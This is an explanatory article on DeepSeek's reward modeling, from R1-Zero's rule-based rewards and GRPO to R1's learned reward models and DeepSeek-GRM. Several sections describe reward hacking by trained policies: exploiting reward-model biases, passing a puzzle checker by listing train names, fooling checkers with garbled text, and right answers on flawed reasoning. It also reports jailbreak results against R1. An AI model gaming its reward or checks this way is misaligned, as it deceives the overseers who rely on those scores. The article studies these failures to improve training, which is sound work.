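# DeepSeek's reward modeling research, from R1's rule-based rewards to DeepSeek-GRM

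## How rule-based rewards trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released two language models for reasoning in January 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. It trained R1-Zero, the more experimental of the two, by reinforcement learning alone, on problems whose answers a computer program could check. In April 2025, DeepSeek researchers published DeepSeek-GRM, a model that scores answers to questions no program can check. Both projects deal with a practical problem in AI alignment. Training pushes a model toward whatever its score measures, which may not be what people want.

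A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to set those probabilities, which produces a base model. They then usually fine-tune the base model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes its own answers to a prompt. Each answer receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

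A fixed program can compute the reward for some tasks, but for others, such as judging which of two poems is better, developers usually train a second neural network, called a reward model. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or another model mark the better one, and train the network to score that one higher. The standard loss for a pair is −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ is the score of the preferred response, s₂ is the score of the other, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is close to zero when s₁ is far above s₂ and grows as s₁ falls below s₂. After training on enough pairs, the network can score responses that nobody has compared.

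Such a score predicts someone's judgment and is sometimes wrong. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, for instance, training will reinforce padding along with quality. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through flaws in the scoring, without doing what the scoring was meant to measure. A common safeguard is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning.

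### DeepSeek's rewards before R1

Before R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers had used a learned reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 math questions for *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They labeled the reward model's training data by whether answers were correct, so a rule still influenced the rewards, but only indirectly. Scoring each step of the reasoning worked better than scoring only the finished answer. They also found that a reward model could become outdated as the policy changed, so they kept training it on new samples from the policy, with 10% of older data mixed in.

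The same researchers acknowledged that no one can guarantee a reward signal is always reliable, especially on very complex tasks. They gave the example of PRM800K, a set of step-by-step judgments from well-trained annotators, in which about 20% of the labels are wrong.

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (June 2024) is harder to reconcile with R1-Zero's later use of rule-based rewards. A simple rule can reward code, since a compiler can run it against tests. DeepSeek nevertheless trained a reward model on the compiler's results and compared the two as training signals. The reward model gave clearly better results on DeepSeek's in-house test sets from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and DeepSeek used it in all subsequent experiments. The researchers thought it was more robust than the raw compiler signal and generalized better.

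By December 2024 the company had divided the work by type of task. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), rules scored whatever rules could check, because that approach is "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A reward model handled the rest. It judged whether a free-form answer matched a known correct one, and it scored creative writing, where there is no correct answer to match. To make hacking less likely, DeepSeek trained this reward model on data that included the reasoning behind each score as well as the score. It also had V3 judge answers to open-ended questions and take a vote over its own judgments. On RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better response, voting over six judgments raised V3's average from 87.0 to 89.6. (V3 was not wholly prior to R1: an internal R1 model generated its reasoning data.)

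### The two rewards

DeepSeek first described R1-Zero in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) then published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in *Nature* that September. A much longer revision of the preprint followed in January 2026.

Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning because they hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model finds by itself. They put each problem into a short template with instructions to reason first, inside one pair of tags, and then answer inside another. They included no advice on how to reason because they wanted to observe how the model developed during training without steering the content of its answers.

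Two rules then scored each response.

- **The accuracy reward** checks the final answer. For a math problem the model has to put its result in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer: 1 for a match, 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the system runs the code against a set of tests. For a multiple-choice question it checks the chosen option.
- **The format reward** checks that the reasoning sits between the required tags.

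DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight. Neither rule checks the reasoning, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the argument behind it is sound, muddled or mistaken. Researchers also call such scores "verifiable rewards" (*Sailing by the Stars*, 2025), and the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, is now common.

This kind of rule is only as reliable as its test cases. Programming-contest sites do not publish their full test sets, so DeepSeek had to make its own for the 7,655 contest problems it gathered for R1's fine-tuning data. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek discarded the tests that known-correct solutions failed, then selected tests that caught known-wrong ones. The resulting checker is a fixed program, but a language model helped write it, and a wrong solution that passes every test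 still counts as correct.

### From rewards to training: GRPO

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeekMath* team had introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, and then reinforces answers that beat the estimate. GRPO does without the extra network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer *i*, meaning how strongly training pushes toward or away from it, is

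Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is that answer's reward, r is the list of all rewards in the group, and std is the standard deviation.

In R1-Zero's training, each group had 16 answers to the same question. If 4 are correct, four rewards are 1 and twelve are 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer to a hard question. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

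The format reward is part of the same calculation. If it is also worth 1 point and all 16 answers have their tags in place, the rewards become 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. The mean rises to 1.25 and the standard deviation stays at 0.433. The advantages don't change, because a reward that every answer earns raises each answer's total and the mean by the same amount.

Early in training, the model does not yet use the tags reliably. If there are again 4 correct answers, but only half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones carry the tags, two answers score 2, eight score 1 and six score 0. Their advantages are about +1.89, +0.38 and −1.13. Six of the eight answers that score 1 are wrong, but training still nudges the policy toward them, because equal weighting gives a tagged wrong answer the same reward as an untagged correct one. The effect fades as the tags become routine and does little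 harm here, but it shows how a second reward term can reinforce something other than the goal.

The full objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It clips that ratio to a range around 1, which limits the size of any single update, and subtracts the KL penalty. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek kept the penalty light, with a coefficient of 0.001 against 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The policy could therefore move far from its starting point over a long run, so keeping training on course depended mostly on the reward.

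### The problems

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 80,000 reasoning prompts in four groups:

| Type | Prompts | What the rule checks |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation against the reference |
| Code | 17,000 | Whether the program passes hidden tests |
| Science (STEM) | 22,000 | The option chosen from four to eight |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number |

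The math problems range from regional contests to international olympiads. Most of the science questions are about chemistry (46.5%) or biology (30.7%). The logic set mixes puzzles from the web with synthetic ones, such as ciphers and deductions from a fixed set of premises. DeepSeek also describes 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub issues, where the corrected code has to pass the project's unit tests.

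DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. A proof has no final value to match, so a checker would have to follow the argument. This was a large omission for a model meant to reason mathematically, and DeepSeek later tried to fill it with a trained verifier. The choice of reward also shaped the choice of problems, since DeepSeek selected tasks that a program could grade.

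Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers, and that this amounted to 1.6 passes through the data. These figures do not quite fit the table above, since 10,400 steps of 32 questions make about 333,000 questions, or roughly four passes over 80,000 prompts. R1-Zero may have trained on more prompts than the published list contains.

### What the training produced

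DeepSeek's main measure was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. The January 2025 preprint reported a final accuracy of 71.0%. The difference may reflect extra training, as accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. A majority vote over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. This was a striking result in early 2025, roughly matching an early version of OpenAI's o1, but newer models have since surpassed it.

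The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly went back over earlier steps. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent over the run. DeepSeek's rules didn't reward length or rechecking. Rechecking presumably spread because answers that contained it were more often right.

The AIME figure may be inflated, because the contest took place early in 2024 and the base model's training data, which runs to July 2024, could include some of the problems or their solutions. DeepSeek filtered out text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this cannot catch paraphrases. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad from later in 2024 is cleaner evidence, because that contest postdates the training data.

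It is less clear how much of the gain came from the accuracy of the reward. *Sailing by the Stars* cites research in which random and even incorrect rewards could substitute for correct ones with some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. In such cases, reinforcement learning seems to bring out abilities the model already has. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar result, in which training made the majority answer right more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. Guo and colleagues credit the base model with "substantial potential" that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation can unlock. Only repeating the experiment with random and incorrect rewards on DeepSeek-V3-Base could show whether a less accurate verifier would have unlocked as much.

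The drawbacks of the narrow reward are easier to see. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because it shares R1-Zero's base model but was trained with conventional fine-tuning and a mix of rewards. DeepSeek itself reported the scores below, in Guo and colleagues' paper for R1-Zero and in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* for V3.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math contest) | 39.2 | 77.9 |
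| CNMO 2024 (Chinese math olympiad) | 43.2 | 88.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, judged by a model) | 70.0 | 24.7 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests, judged by a model) | 85.5 | 53.6 |

R1-Zero is much stronger on tasks where a program can check the answer than on tasks judged by readers' preferences. Its output was often hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, the reasoning text before the final answer. R1-Zero was doing what the rules rewarded, so this was not reward hacking. The rules were very hard to cheat but covered only a small part of what people want from a model. They did not reward clarity, tone or staying in one language, so R1-Zero got no training in these.

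### Why DeepSeek kept reward models out

DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks, and it stated the first, reward hacking, more firmly in later versions of the paper. In the January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers wrote that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning. In *Nature*, Guo and colleagues wrote that they had observed that such models "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale RL", and the revised preprint has nearly the same sentence. The statement also widened from a remark about how DeepSeek developed R1-Zero to a policy for reasoning tasks in general. In a passage on failed experiments, however, the first preprint had already stated without qualification that a model which scores individual reasoning steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

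The second reason is that a reward model needs retraining once the policy has learned to exploit it, which takes computing power and complicates the whole process. The wording of this reason barely changed, although "additional training resources" became "substantial computational resources". The reason is plausible, since DeepSeek had already had to update a reward model to keep up with the policy in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek's rule-based checkers take up no GPU memory, but they are slow enough that engineers had to run them in parallel with other stages to hide the delay. In software engineering, a single check can take so long that DeepSeek was unable to apply reinforcement learning at scale.

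The evidence for the first reason is weaker than the confident wording suggests. The hacking that DeepSeek documents with data involved a reward model for helpfulness, used later in training R1, rather than one that scored math or code. The *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* experiment, where a reward model did better than the compiler, is evidence against the first reason, though it came from an earlier and different training setup.

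*CodeScaler* (2026), from outside DeepSeek, has reopened the question for code with a learned reward model that matched or beat rule-based rewards on every dataset tested, with gains of 0.64 to 2.18 points on two synthetic ones. Its developers credit the finer-grained signal, which can distinguish between two failing programs when a pass-or-fail test cannot. They trained the model on preference data from verified problems, so the learned score still depends on rules. Two other reward models in the same comparison, one of them built specifically for code, failed to beat the rules. The policies had 8 and 14 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion, so the result does not test DeepSeek's claim at its original scale. It does suggest that a sufficiently good learned reward can work for checkable tasks, but that most learned rewards are not yet good enough.

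DeepSeek had no rule for scoring tasks such as writing. Guo and colleagues list among their method's limits that a dependable reward is hard to build for such tasks, and that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit the longer training runs. R1 was meant to handle these tasks too, so DeepSeek went back to learned reward models for them.

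## Where R1 used reward models, and how they were hacked

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone, but R1's longer training process also used learned reward models.

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a readable, first-person style. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using rule-based rewards like R1-Zero's. In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting checkpoint to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual answers and other general material, and fine-tuned the base model again on the combined set. Finally, it ran a second round of reinforcement learning, using both rule-based rewards and reward models, to produce R1.

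To stop the model from mixing languages, as R1-Zero had, DeepSeek only needed to add another rule, which rewarded the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language stable but made its coding slightly worse. DeepSeek trained two reward models for helpfulness and safety, which are much harder to put into a formula.

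### The helpfulness and safety models

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3 picked the better response in each pair, using instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark. These require the judge to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it, and then choose one of five verdicts, ranging from one response being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better.

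V3 judged each pair four times. DeepSeek randomized the order of the responses, since a judge may favor whichever comes first, and averaged the four verdicts. It kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. If a slight preference counts as 1 and a significant one as 2, a pair could pass only if V3 rated one response significantly better at least once. DeepSeek also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favor long answers.

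Averaging V3's four verdicts only cancels errors that vary from one judgment to the next. If V3 consistently overrates a confident tone, all four verdicts will share that bias and the reward model will learn it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward models as a way to capture human preferences, but the helpfulness model predicts V3's verdicts, which are only estimates of what people would prefer.

DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts, each with a response labeled safe or unsafe under its guidelines. The model classifies each response without comparing it to others. During R1's training, each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and only the matching model scored the answer. An unsafe answer to a helpfulness prompt therefore reduced the policy's reward only if the helpfulness model gave it a low score.

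The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to judge its usefulness to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model also scores the chain of thought, since harmful content can appear there too. Rewarding reasoning text can make it less reliable as evidence of how a model reached its answer, because training then favors reasoning that scores well, whether or not it is accurate.

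### The final 400 steps

The second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. It published scores for the model after each of the four stages:

| Stage just completed | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Codeforces rating | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | 50.1 | 77.0 | 1534 | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with rules | 55.8 | 73.2 | 1687 | 74.0 |
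| Second fine-tuning | 62.1 | 75.6 | 1746 | 78.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with rules and reward models (R1) | 87.6 | 92.3 | 2029 | 79.8 |

The last stage raised AlpacaEval 2.0 by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. Most of its steps used only rules, so we can't tell from the table exactly what the reward models contributed. But the earlier round, which used only rules, raised AlpacaEval by just 5.7 points and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8, so the reward models probably account for most of the later gain.

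The Arena-Hard result is less impressive than it looks because DeepSeek had labeled the helpfulness data with that benchmark's judging prompt. The benchmark uses a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, but the same criteria that R1's training had rewarded. Chatbot Arena, where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models, gives better evidence that people liked R1's answers. In late January 2025, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the site's ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. The ranking doesn't show how much the last training stage contributed.

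### The evidence of hacking

DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps because it had found that more training on the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking". As evidence, the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph in which the reward from the helpfulness model rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls. DeepSeek attributes this to the policy exploiting systematic biases in the reward model, and says this exploitation can damage performance on complex reasoning.

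This single curve is ambiguous evidence of hacking. It covers only the helpfulness reward model, which wasn't meant to measure programming skill. Training on general requests might erode that skill even if every reward were accurate. DeepSeek could have tested for hacking directly by asking people to compare answers from early and late in the run. If the late answers had scored higher but people hadn't liked them any better, the reward model would clearly have been at fault. The graph does show that the reward can rise without the model being trained improving overall, which is reason enough to stop early.

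The short run seems to have worked, since R1's Codeforces rating went up over the whole stage. DeepSeek reports keeping most of the settings from the first round, which included a very light KL penalty, so the step limit was probably the main safeguard. But this limit also restricts how much the policy can learn from the reward. DeepSeek acknowledged this and hoped a robust reward model would eventually make the limit unnecessary. DeepSeek-GRM is one attempt to build such a model.

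### Reward models for reasoning

DeepSeek did try learned rewards for reasoning while developing R1, in the form of process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Step-by-step scores had worked well in *DeepSeekMath*, but at R1's scale DeepSeek ran into three problems:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels do not scale.
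- The policy learns to hack the reward model.

DeepSeek cites a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues for the claim about hacking and presents no data of its own. DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at picking the best of several finished responses and helped guide a search, but were not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It also cautioned that its failure with these models does not prove that the approach can't work.

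DeepSeek had more confidence in language models that compare an answer with a known correct one. It used V3 this way to select some of R1's fine-tuning data, and it lists the method alongside rules as a robust protection against reward hacking.

Experiments by other researchers had more mixed results. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed R1-Zero's recipe with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first tested rule-based checkers on math answers. Answers the checkers accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because the answer was written in an unexpected form. Having a small language model recheck the rejected answers raised the trained model's average score on six math benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

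The same study then tested models fine-tuned specifically to check answers. Some were more accurate on a fixed test set but easier to hack once a policy trained against them. Garbled text could fool every checker that wrote out its reasoning, even though each had the correct answer for comparison. Checkers that gave only a verdict were notably more robust. These results support DeepSeek's wariness of learned rewards for reasoning better than its own curve does. They also suggest that DeepSeek was too confident about models with a reference answer.

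### Rules can be gamed too

One objection to DeepSeek's position is that policies can exploit rules too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) demonstrates this with puzzles in which some trains head east and others west, and the model has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple checker tests whether the proposed rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. A model can pass this test by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter checker first renames the trains, so the list fails but a real rule still works.

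The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the simple checker and one with the stricter checker. In the run with the simple checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the simple checker's score kept climbing while the stricter checker's leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

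Only the checker differed, so this is strong evidence that a weak rule can cause hacking, at least for one kind of puzzle and a fairly small model. R1's math and logic rewards are less exposed to this trick than its code rewards because they compare an answer with a reference, while the code rewards depend on tests.

Weak tests do not always do much harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests did reward bad code, since about half of the programs that passed them but failed the extra tests were actually wrong. Yet after 400 steps, the two trained models' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.20 percentage points, and wrong programs did not become more common during training.

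*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a wider disagreement over whether reinforcement learning preserves errors the base model already makes or amplifies them. Zhang's result fits the first view, and Helff and colleagues' result fits the second, more worrying one. The results probably differ because listing the trains works on every puzzle, so each success reinforces the same trick, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests usually doesn't help with the next task. If so, the number of errors a checker makes matters less than whether one strategy can exploit many of them.

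A rule can also accept a right answer that rests on wrong reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same roughly 9,000 math problems. They rewarded one version only for its final answer, while the other got its reward from a reward model that scored the whole solution against criteria written for that problem. Each version then made 1,024 attempts at every problem on the 2024 AIME. The answer-only version produced at least one correct answer with sound reasoning on 26.7% of problems, compared with 62.6% for the other. "Miracle steps", where the right result appears without a derivation, fell by 71%.

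Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the criteria and judged the final solutions. This could favor the model trained on those criteria, but checks by human experts found no such preference. The experiment also doesn't show that answer-only rewards make reasoning worse than it was before training. *FAPO* (2025) reports that 20% to 40% of correct answers across various models involve flawed reasoning, but a simulation of training suggests that this share falls as a model improves.

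R1 can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad medalists and people with relevant doctoral training grade its solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Where a problem had a definite final answer, R1 got it right 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. This is what one would expect from a reward that never checks the argument, but it does not prove that the reward was to blame, since these problems are exceptionally hard and o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 did no better on the same measure.

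DeepSeek's preference for rules seems reasonable for tasks with a short, definite answer, but less so where a rule checks only part of what matters. Helff and colleagues could fix their puzzle checker with a better rule. Mang and colleagues needed a learned reward model to judge the reasoning, which brings back the risk of reward hacking that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

### Safety results

DeepSeek tested R1's safety on 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o labeled each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the overall percentage of unsafe responses.

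| Model | Original questions | With jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with external filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |

DeepSeek's online service has a filter that looks for risky keywords and sends flagged conversations to V3 for review. The filter is very effective, though partly because it blocks so much. With it on, 87.3% of R1's responses to jailbreak prompts were refusals. The downloadable version of R1 doesn't include the filter, and DeepSeek recommends that developers add a similar one.

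The unfiltered results are poor for a model trained with a dedicated safety reward. R1's reasoning text may be part of the problem. On six public safety benchmarks, R1's average score without the filter was about four points higher when DeepSeek evaluated only the final answer. Nearly all of that difference came from one benchmark, where DeepSeek attributes R1's weak performance to questions about copyright.

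The comparison with V3 does not show whether R1 was easier to jailbreak because of its reward design, in which safety rewards entered only in the last 400 steps. Although the two models share a base model, R1 had different fine-tuning data and far more reinforcement learning on reasoning, and it reasons at length before answering. Any of these differences could also have made it easier to jailbreak. To measure the rewards' effect, DeepSeek would have to train versions of R1 that differ only in how safety is rewarded.

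## How DeepSeek-GRM writes criteria and scores answers

DeepSeek-GRM is a language model meant to score answers to open-ended requests. For each query, it first writes criteria for a good answer, which DeepSeek calls principles. It then writes an assessment of the responses against those criteria, called a critique, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. R1's helpfulness reward model handled the same kind of request, but it gave no reasons for its scores, and DeepSeek could train R1 against it for only 400 steps.

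### Numbers, comparisons and written judgments

A scalar reward model, such as the one for helpfulness in R1's training, takes a query and a response and outputs a number. This is fast, but the same input always produces the same number, so running the model again gives no new information. Semi-scalar models also write a critique, but produce the score as a separate numerical output.

A pairwise judge reads two responses and picks the better one, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it labeled R1's helpfulness data. If the judge writes out its reasoning, its verdict can vary between runs, and developers can combine several runs in a vote. But a pairwise judge can't rate a single response, and GRPO needs a reward for every response in a group. For a group of 16, as in R1-Zero's training, comparing every pair would take 120 judgments, and developers would still need a way to turn wins into rewards.

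DeepSeek-GRM is a pointwise generative reward model. "Pointwise" means that the model gives each response its own score, and "generative" means that it writes the scores as part of its text, and a simple program then extracts them. The same format works for one response or several. Because the model samples its text, repeated runs can produce different principles and scores, and DeepSeek can combine the runs. Using more computation this way after training is called inference-time scaling.

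The model reads all the responses together before it writes its principles, so the responses can influence the principles it uses to score them. One response's score can also depend on which others are present.

### A pilot experiment on principles

DeepSeek's researchers first tested whether principles help a model judge responses. They had GPT-4o write its own principles and then score pairs of responses from Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench where the worse response is often convincing. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with them. The researchers then kept only the principles that had led to correct judgments, and GPT-4o's accuracy with those was 77.8%.

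These differences are small. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so the drop is about one pair and the gain about eight. The filtered result is also a best case, because the researchers used the correct verdicts to filter, and those aren't available for a new query. Still, the pilot suggested that the quality of the principles matters more than simply having some, and that a model might have to learn to write good ones.

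### How DeepSeek trained the judge

The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), has two stages. In the first, DeepSeek samples several judgments of each query and its responses, and compares the scores with a label that identifies the best response. It discards judgments that score the wrong response highest, and queries that every sampled judgment got right, because they are too easy for the model to learn much from. It then fine-tunes the model on the remaining judgments.

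A very hard query, however, may produce no correct judgments to keep. To address this, DeepSeek used hinted sampling, in which the prompt tells the model which response is best and asks for a judgment. Hints produced more correct verdicts, but the model took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. A model given the verdict can repeat it without finding the mistake in the other response. Fine-tuning on these critiques could teach the model to skip the analysis, and it will have no hint when it judges new responses. The researchers saw this as a reason to add reinforcement learning, in which the model has to reach the verdict by itself.

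The second stage uses GRPO, with the judge as the policy. If S is the score the judge gives a response, the reward for one judgment is

+1 if S(best) > S(i) for every other response i, and −1 otherwise

where "best" is the response with the preference label. Suppose there are three responses and the label favors the second. Scores of 6, 7 and 4 earn +1, and so do scores of 2, 10 and 2. Scores of 7, 7 and 4 earn −1, because a tie doesn't count. The rule teaches the judge which response to put on top but not how far apart the scores should be, although the gaps can matter when another model later trains on them. (For training examples with a single response, the score had to match a label of correct or incorrect.)

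Unlike R1-Zero, the judge got no reward for following the format. DeepSeek instead relied on a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.08, 80 times R1-Zero's, to preserve the format and prevent severe biases.

DeepSeek-GRM is built for tasks that no rule can check, but it is itself trained with a rule. That rule is as mechanical as the one for math answers, but its reference is weaker because a preference label records a person's or a model's opinion instead of a verifiable answer. DeepSeek's training data drew on public datasets such as HelpSteer2, where people compared the responses, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 originally rated them.

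A correct verdict is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct math answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a guess is rarely right, while a judge that guesses between two responses is right about half the time. The rule never checks the principles or the critique, so a judgment that picks the right response for a bad reason gets the full reward. This probably happens much more often than with math problems. Over many examples, training should still favor principles that tend to lead to the labeled verdict. Such principles are useful for predicting preferences, but a person reading them might not agree with them.

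### Combining several judgments

To use more computation on a query, DeepSeek samples *k* judgments and adds up each response's scores:

total(i) = S₁(i) + S₂(i) + … + Sₖ(i)

Each judgment scores a response with a whole number from 1 to 10, so ties are common. Adding the scores from three judgments gives a total from 3 to 30, which allows finer distinctions, and each judgment can include principles that the others did not include. DeepSeek shuffles the responses before each sample, as it did when V3 labeled R1's helpfulness data, so it has to match the scores to the original responses before adding them.

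One of DeepSeek's published examples concerns the Tribonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the three before it. The judge compared two responses three times and received them in reverse order the second and third times. The table lists all the scores in the original response order.

| Sample | Shown first | Response 1 | Response 2 | Meta reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
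| 1 | Response 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | Response 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | Response 2 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total, all samples | | 20 | 27 | |
| Total, samples 2 and 3 | | 12 | 19 | |

Response 2 wins by 27 to 20. If DeepSeek had not undone the reversal, Response 1 would have won by the same score, because the only sample in the original order is a tie.

The last column comes from the meta reward model, a second network that scores the judgments so that DeepSeek can drop the poor ones before voting. DeepSeek trained this scalar model to predict whether a judgment agrees with the preference label. Keeping the best two of the three samples here removes the tied one and leaves totals of 12 and 19. The verdict and the seven-point margin stay the same because the tied sample gave both answers the same score.

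The very low score for sample 1 makes sense given this training. A tie counts as wrong whichever response the label favors, so the meta reward model can reject a tie without using any facts about Tribonacci numbers. In harder cases it has to assess the critique's quality, which depends on the same kind of labels as the judge, so it is not an independent check on errors in those labels.

The example also shows why a few samples may not be enough. Response 2 was shown first in both of the samples it won and second in the one it tied. It may well be the better response, but a judge biased toward the first position would produce the same pattern, and the filter removed the only sample in the other order. With more samples, shuffling should even out this bias. As with V3's averaged verdicts, errors shared by all the judgments would remain, such as the omission of a criterion that the model never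 writes.

### People's principles and the model's

Anthropic had used written principles to train a model in 2022, but people wrote those principles in advance. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) lists 16 principles about harmlessness. A model criticized and revised its own responses to harmful requests, using a randomly drawn principle for each revision, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revised responses. A model then compared pairs of responses, again using a random principle, such as choosing the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

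SPCT starts with labels based on human judgment and trains the model to write principles that lead to them. Constitutional AI instead has people choose the principles, which a model then applies to produce the harmlessness labels.

A fixed list of principles is easier to inspect than principles written for each query. Bai and colleagues argued that tens of thousands of preference labels reveal little about what a model is being trained to do, even when they are public, because nobody can summarize so much information. People can read, debate and edit a list of 16 principles. When some models trained too long on the constitutional reward became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and behavior seemed to improve. DeepSeek-GRM has no fixed list to edit, and although anyone can read the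 principles behind a single judgment, the principles for hundreds of thousands of queries would be about as hard to survey as the labels.

However, only a few people may have approved a list of principles. Bai and colleagues called their selection "fairly ad hoc" and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles. They also warned that using AI to supervise AI could obscure how decisions are made.

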